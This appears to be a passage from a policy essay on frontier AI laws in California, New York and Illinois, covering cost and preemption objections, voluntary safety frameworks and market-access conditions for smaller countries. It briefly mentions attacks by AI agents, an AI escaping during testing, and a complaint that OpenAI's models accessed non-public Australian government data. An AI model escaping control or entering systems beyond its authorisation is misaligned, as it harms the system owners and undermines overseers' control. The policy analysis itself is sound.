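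Cost is another objection. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller competitors have less money to absorb such costs. Companies also fear conflicting duties in different states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's December 2025 order for federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order can lead to years of litigation, though it can't repeal a state law.

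These objections are stronger against fixed numbers than against having a baseline. A legislature can require regular testing, incident reports and a working shutdown procedure, and let an agency set the test methods and intervals, which it can revise within months. Lawmakers should still specify what the agency must achieve. When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Companies that ask for flexibility often also ask for certainty, and a statute written only in general terms gives them little of either.

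### Do voluntary schemes delay legislation?

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a law based on company practice. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law requires a report on each new model, and a developer can meet that requirement by publishing a system card, which the leading companies were already doing. California could regulate quickly because it was requiring things these companies knew how to do.

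The same history can support the opposite view, that legislators might have insisted on something stronger sooner if companies had published no frameworks. Newsom vetoed mandatory audits in 2024, signed a transparency law in 2025, and returned to audits in 2026. In between, the working group he set up after the veto warned of "potentially irreversible harms", according to Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. But developers also lobbied hard against the 2024 bill, so it's difficult to blame the delay on their voluntary promises. A series of attacks by AI agents revived the stronger measures.

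Voluntary practice seems to speed up legislation on what companies already do and slow it down on the rest. Frameworks and system cards became legal requirements within about two years of Anthropic's first policy. Companies had no established practice of reporting an escape during testing, and California's law did not cover that danger. A legislator who borrows from company documents should therefore also list recent incidents and check which ones the borrowed text would have covered.

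OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws gradually become a national standard. Calvin thinks this is just normal federalism. Such a standard may be forming. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the California, New York and Illinois laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. OpenAI also wants a federal law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress after winning a seat there.

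### Countries without frontier developers

A country can regulate frontier AI developers even if none are based there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is. Any other government can make the same obligations a condition of access to its market, or at least of selling to its public services.

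A small country's bargaining power depends on the size of its market. If its customers bring a developer $500,000 in profit a year, the developer will probably send a copy of an audit it already has, but it might leave rather than pay $1 million for a new one. A small country does best by asking for documents that exist anyway, such as the framework a company gave the AI Office, its California transparency report and, from 2028, proof of its Illinois audit. The country can then spend its own money on what those documents leave out, such as tests in its own language.

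A bill in the Illinois General Assembly shows how a law can recognise compliance with rules made elsewhere. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would meet some of the bill's duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements, or made an agreement with a federal agency. Companies like such clauses. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the rules of similar democratic regimes. However, a country that accepts compliance with foreign rules also accepts any gaps in them, and may have no say when the EU or California loosens a rule. It could limit the risk by recognising only the version in force on a given date and deciding whether to accept each revision.

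Conditions on market access do little about models whose weights anyone can download, and they don't automatically cover harm from testing abroad. California's complaint says that in June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Australia's rules on what companies may sell there wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody was selling anything. But a country can require developers, as a condition of access, to report within 48 hours any incident in which their models enter systems in that country, including during tests elsewhere. Several countries could adopt the same condition and reporting form. Complying would then cost developers little, while leaving to avoid the condition would mean losing revenue from all those markets.
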